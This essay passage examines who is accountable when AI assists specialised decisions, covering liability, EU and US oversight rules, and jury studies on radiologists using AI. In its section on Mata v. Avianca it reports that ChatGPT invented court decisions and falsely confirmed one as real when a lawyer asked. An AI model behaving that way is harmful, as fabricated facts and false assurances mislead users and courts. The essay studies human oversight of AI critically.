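Someone who understood nothing can also be liable, meaning legally required to pay for harm or accept a penalty. Under strict liability, the maker of a faulty kettle may have to compensate a burned customer no matter how careful the maker was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal link, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The law could therefore make the hospital pay for the clerk's decisions regardless of what anyone understood.

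Payment would help the family, but it wouldn't explain the decision or prevent the next mistake. Strict liability also makes the most sense for organisations that can buy insurance or change the product. The clerk can do neither, and punishing the clerk wouldn't make the hospital safer if the next clerk knew as little.

The builder, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) and the user could also share responsibility, so that no single person has to understand everything. Passi and Singh recommend this for agents. OpenAI told users "you're always in control" when it announced its agent mode, and Passi and Singh object because this made users responsible. They want builders and deployers to give overseers what they need to do the job. They also want deployers to secure access to the relevant records and an independent review when something goes wrong.

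Sharing accountability works only if knowledge of a problem reaches the people who can act on it. Suppose the vendor of a CT tool knows that the tool often misses bleeds in children, but its warning never gets past the hospital's purchasing department. The radiologists could prevent harm by checking children's scans more closely, but they don't know they need to.

A contract can shift liability for an AI system's mistakes to its users without giving them any knowledge of where the system is likely to be wrong. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The software's developer was not liable, because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

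These objections narrow the argument's conclusion. The person writing the prompts doesn't have to be the expert, the organisation that pays compensation doesn't have to understand the decision, and several people can each hold part of the knowledge. But every specialised decision about a patient still needs someone who can judge it on its merits, has the power to change it, and knows that doing so is their job, and prompting skill alone doesn't qualify anyone for that role.

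### What the rules require

Few laws specify how much an overseer has to know. The table groups the main European and American rules by what they require of the people who use or review AI output.

| Rule | Domain expertise | Knowledge of AI | Authority to change the decision | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | No | Yes, but no set level | No | Applies since February 2025, weaker since July 2026 |
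| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Only as far as interpreting output requires it | Yes | Yes | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | "Competence", left undefined | Training, left undefined | Yes | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California SB 1120 | Yes, in the specific clinical issues | No | Yes | In force since January 2025 |
| California privacy agency's rules | Not expressly | Yes, for the output in question | Yes | In force since January 2026, with compliance due by January 2027 |
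| US FDA guidance on decision software | Assumes a health professional | No | Assumes it | Revised January 2026, not binding |
| American Bar Association Opinion 512 | Yes, a lawyer's ordinary competence | Yes, a reasonable understanding | Assumes it | Issued July 2024, advisory |

In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended Article 4 of the EU AI Act, which covers AI literacy. Companies that provide or use AI systems used to have to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to support its development, as the new wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* shows. The law firm Steptoe notes that the amended article expects no specific level. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes this as a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort.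 That slightly overstates the change, because the old article already asked companies only to ensure sufficient literacy "to their best extent".

Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or stop the system if necessary. Article 26 requires deployers to give this work to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". Neither article states whether a person overseeing a CT tool has to be a radiologist. Interpreting the tool's output correctly seems to require a radiologist's knowledge, or something close to it, but regulators and courts have not yet settled the question.

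None of the eleven Omnibus changes listed in the guide alters the text of Article 14 or Article 26, but the Omnibus did delay both articles. They will apply to uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Until then, the softened Article 4 is the Act's only general requirement about what staff know.

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, comes closest to explicitly requiring domain expertise. It covers health insurers that use AI to decide whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed doctor or other health professional who is competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues involved may make that decision. A dermatologist would probably not qualify to deny a request for heart surgery. However, the law doesn't require the reviewer to know anything about AI, so a cardiologist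 who doesn't know about automation bias could still qualify.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decisions apply when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decisions in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. A reviewer counts as human involvement only if they know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A loan officer who merely signs what the software recommends doesn't count. But the rules don't specify what a reviewer must know about lending.

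The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its guidance explains which clinical software is not regulated as one. One condition is that health professionals can examine the basis of the software's recommendations themselves, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Tools for patients can't qualify, and neither can tools that analyse medical images, such as the one that looks for bleeds. The guidance therefore assumes that users have expertise and sets requirements for the software.

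The professional rules that cover lawyers' other work also cover their use of AI. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and can't do, but they don't have to be AI experts. They also have to check the tool's output as thoroughly as the tool and task require, and they remain responsible for the advice they give. The opinion is advisory, because each state sets its own binding rules.

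None of these rules requires prompting skill, and they barely address whether a reviewer could explain a decision months later. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, suggests that many organisations can show that a doctor overrode an AI system, but not what the doctor saw, which version of the model was running or whether there was still time to intervene. This is opinion, not research, but it identifies a practical problem, since even an expert can't justify a decision properly if nobody kept the information behind it.

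### Invented cases in court

The best-known court case on AI citations shows why prompting is a poor way to check an answer. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a passenger suing an airline filed a brief that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and ChatGPT had answered that it was. Another lawyer signed the brief without reading the decisions it cited.

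In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He saw nothing inherently improper in using AI for help, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. Anyone with access to a legal database could have found that the decisions didn't exist. A lawyer who read them carefully might also have realized this, since the judge called the legal reasoning in one of them gibberish.

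Schwartz had practised law for about 30 years, so the case isn't evidence that subject knowledge protects people who don't use it. The lawyers were accountable in all three ways. They had the training to assess the decisions, the time and means to look them up, and a duty to do so.

Many others have made the same mistake. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of cases in which courts dealt with material invented by AI. It had passed 500 cases by November 2025 and has grown since. Many of the filings came from people representing themselves, without a lawyer's training or anyone else to check their work.

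### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight. He also found that the policies legitimise flawed or controversial algorithms, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of showing that its system is fit for use. When the system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

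Some American rules give organisations a reason to use reviewers in this way. A business whose reviewers meet California's three conditions avoids the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions, and software that professionals can check for themselves may avoid FDA regulation. These exemptions assume that human review provides protection, but it provides little if the reviewers catch few errors in practice.

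Green would put the burden on institutions. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This would help in the clerk's case, because a hospital that tested its clerks on scans with known bleeds would soon find that they couldn't do the job.

Requiring domain expertise answers only part of Green's criticism. It would rule out the clerk, but a radiologist with 15 seconds per scan might also catch too few errors to justify the system. However, removing a weak oversight rule without replacing it could leave people with no reviewer at all, so Green wants agencies to meet these tests before they use a system.

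### Who loses trust and who gets sued

After an error, people may judge the expert and the AI differently. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine having a leg scanned for a blood clot, and showed them a video of a technician doing the scan. The technician made two mistakes in some versions and none in others. The versions also varied in whether an AI system monitored the scan automatically, the technician asked the AI to check it, or the technician used a reference book without any AI. The technician corrected every mistake, and the scan always succeeded.

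The researchers combined these results with those from 157 people in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), an earlier experiment about academic advising. Mistakes lowered people's opinion of the human expert on all eight measures, including expertise, integrity and willingness to use the same expert again. The mistakes had no significant effect on trust in the AI, or in the expert and the AI as a team.

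This probably isn't a moral crumple zone, though it looks like one. The human made every mistake in the medical experiment and the AI was always right, so people had good reason to think less of the technician and none to think less of the AI. Kim and colleagues also didn't test directly whether trust in the human fell more than trust in the AI. To find a crumple zone, researchers would have to show people an AI error that the expert had no fair chance to catch, and then see whom they blamed.

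In the medical experiment, people also thought the technician was more expert when the AI monitored the scan automatically than when the technician asked it for help. An expert who wants to look competent might therefore hesitate to ask an AI for a second opinion in front of a patient.

Doctors also have to think about lawsuits. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on experiments by Michael Bernstein and other researchers, in which mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. One experiment had 652 jurors and the other had 682, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

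Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient when a radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. About half sided with the patient when the AI had missed it too. In a cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the tumour.

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, so the jurors' harsher judgment came from what the AI had found. That may be fair, because a doctor who has seen a warning has more reason to look again. But it also gives radiologists who want to avoid being sued a reason to go along with the AI even when their own reading is better.

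The experiments can't show what happens to doctors who rightly overrule AI, because the radiologist was wrong in every case. Those doctors seldom end up in court, since their patients have no injury to sue over. The participants also read a short description, which is very different from sitting through a trial with expert witnesses. Bettelheim reports that few legal precedents exist.

A doctor can reduce the legal risk by ordering another scan after every alarm, which Bernstein calls defensive medicine. If one patient in ten has a bleed, and a tool is right for 90% of patients with a bleed and 90% of those without, half of the extra scans will be unnecessary.

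Jurors were more lenient when they knew how often the AI was wrong. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, half of jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did if they knew the tool's false omission rate, the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. Jurors who knew the AI's error rate were also less likely to blame a doctor who had disagreed with it. In the example above, a jury that learned that half the tool's alarms were false might find it easier to understand why a doctor dismissed one.

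The radiologist's procedure also affected how jurors judged the case. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about another missed bleed that the AI had flagged. Penn State reports that jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, than if the radiologist had read it twice. Reading a scan before seeing the AI's result also gives the radiologist an independent opinion to explain and defend. But it takes time, and it didn't improve accuracy when doctors tried something similar with heart sounds.

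Three researchers writing in *JAMA Health Forum* said that deciding when to trust AI places "an immense, almost superhuman, burden" on doctors, according to Healthcare Brew (2025). In November 2026 the American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' group, called for laws that would protect doctors from liability when an AI product used as intended injures a patient. It also wants hospitals and other organisations to be responsible for harmful errors by products they require doctors to use.

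The argument about accountability supports this protection only in some cases. Bettelheim cites the association's example of a system that recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor may have no way to verify. A doctor in that position has no real chance to prevent the harm. A radiologist who has the scan on the screen, enough time and the training to recognise a bleed does have that chance, and is also the person best able to explain to the family what went wrong.
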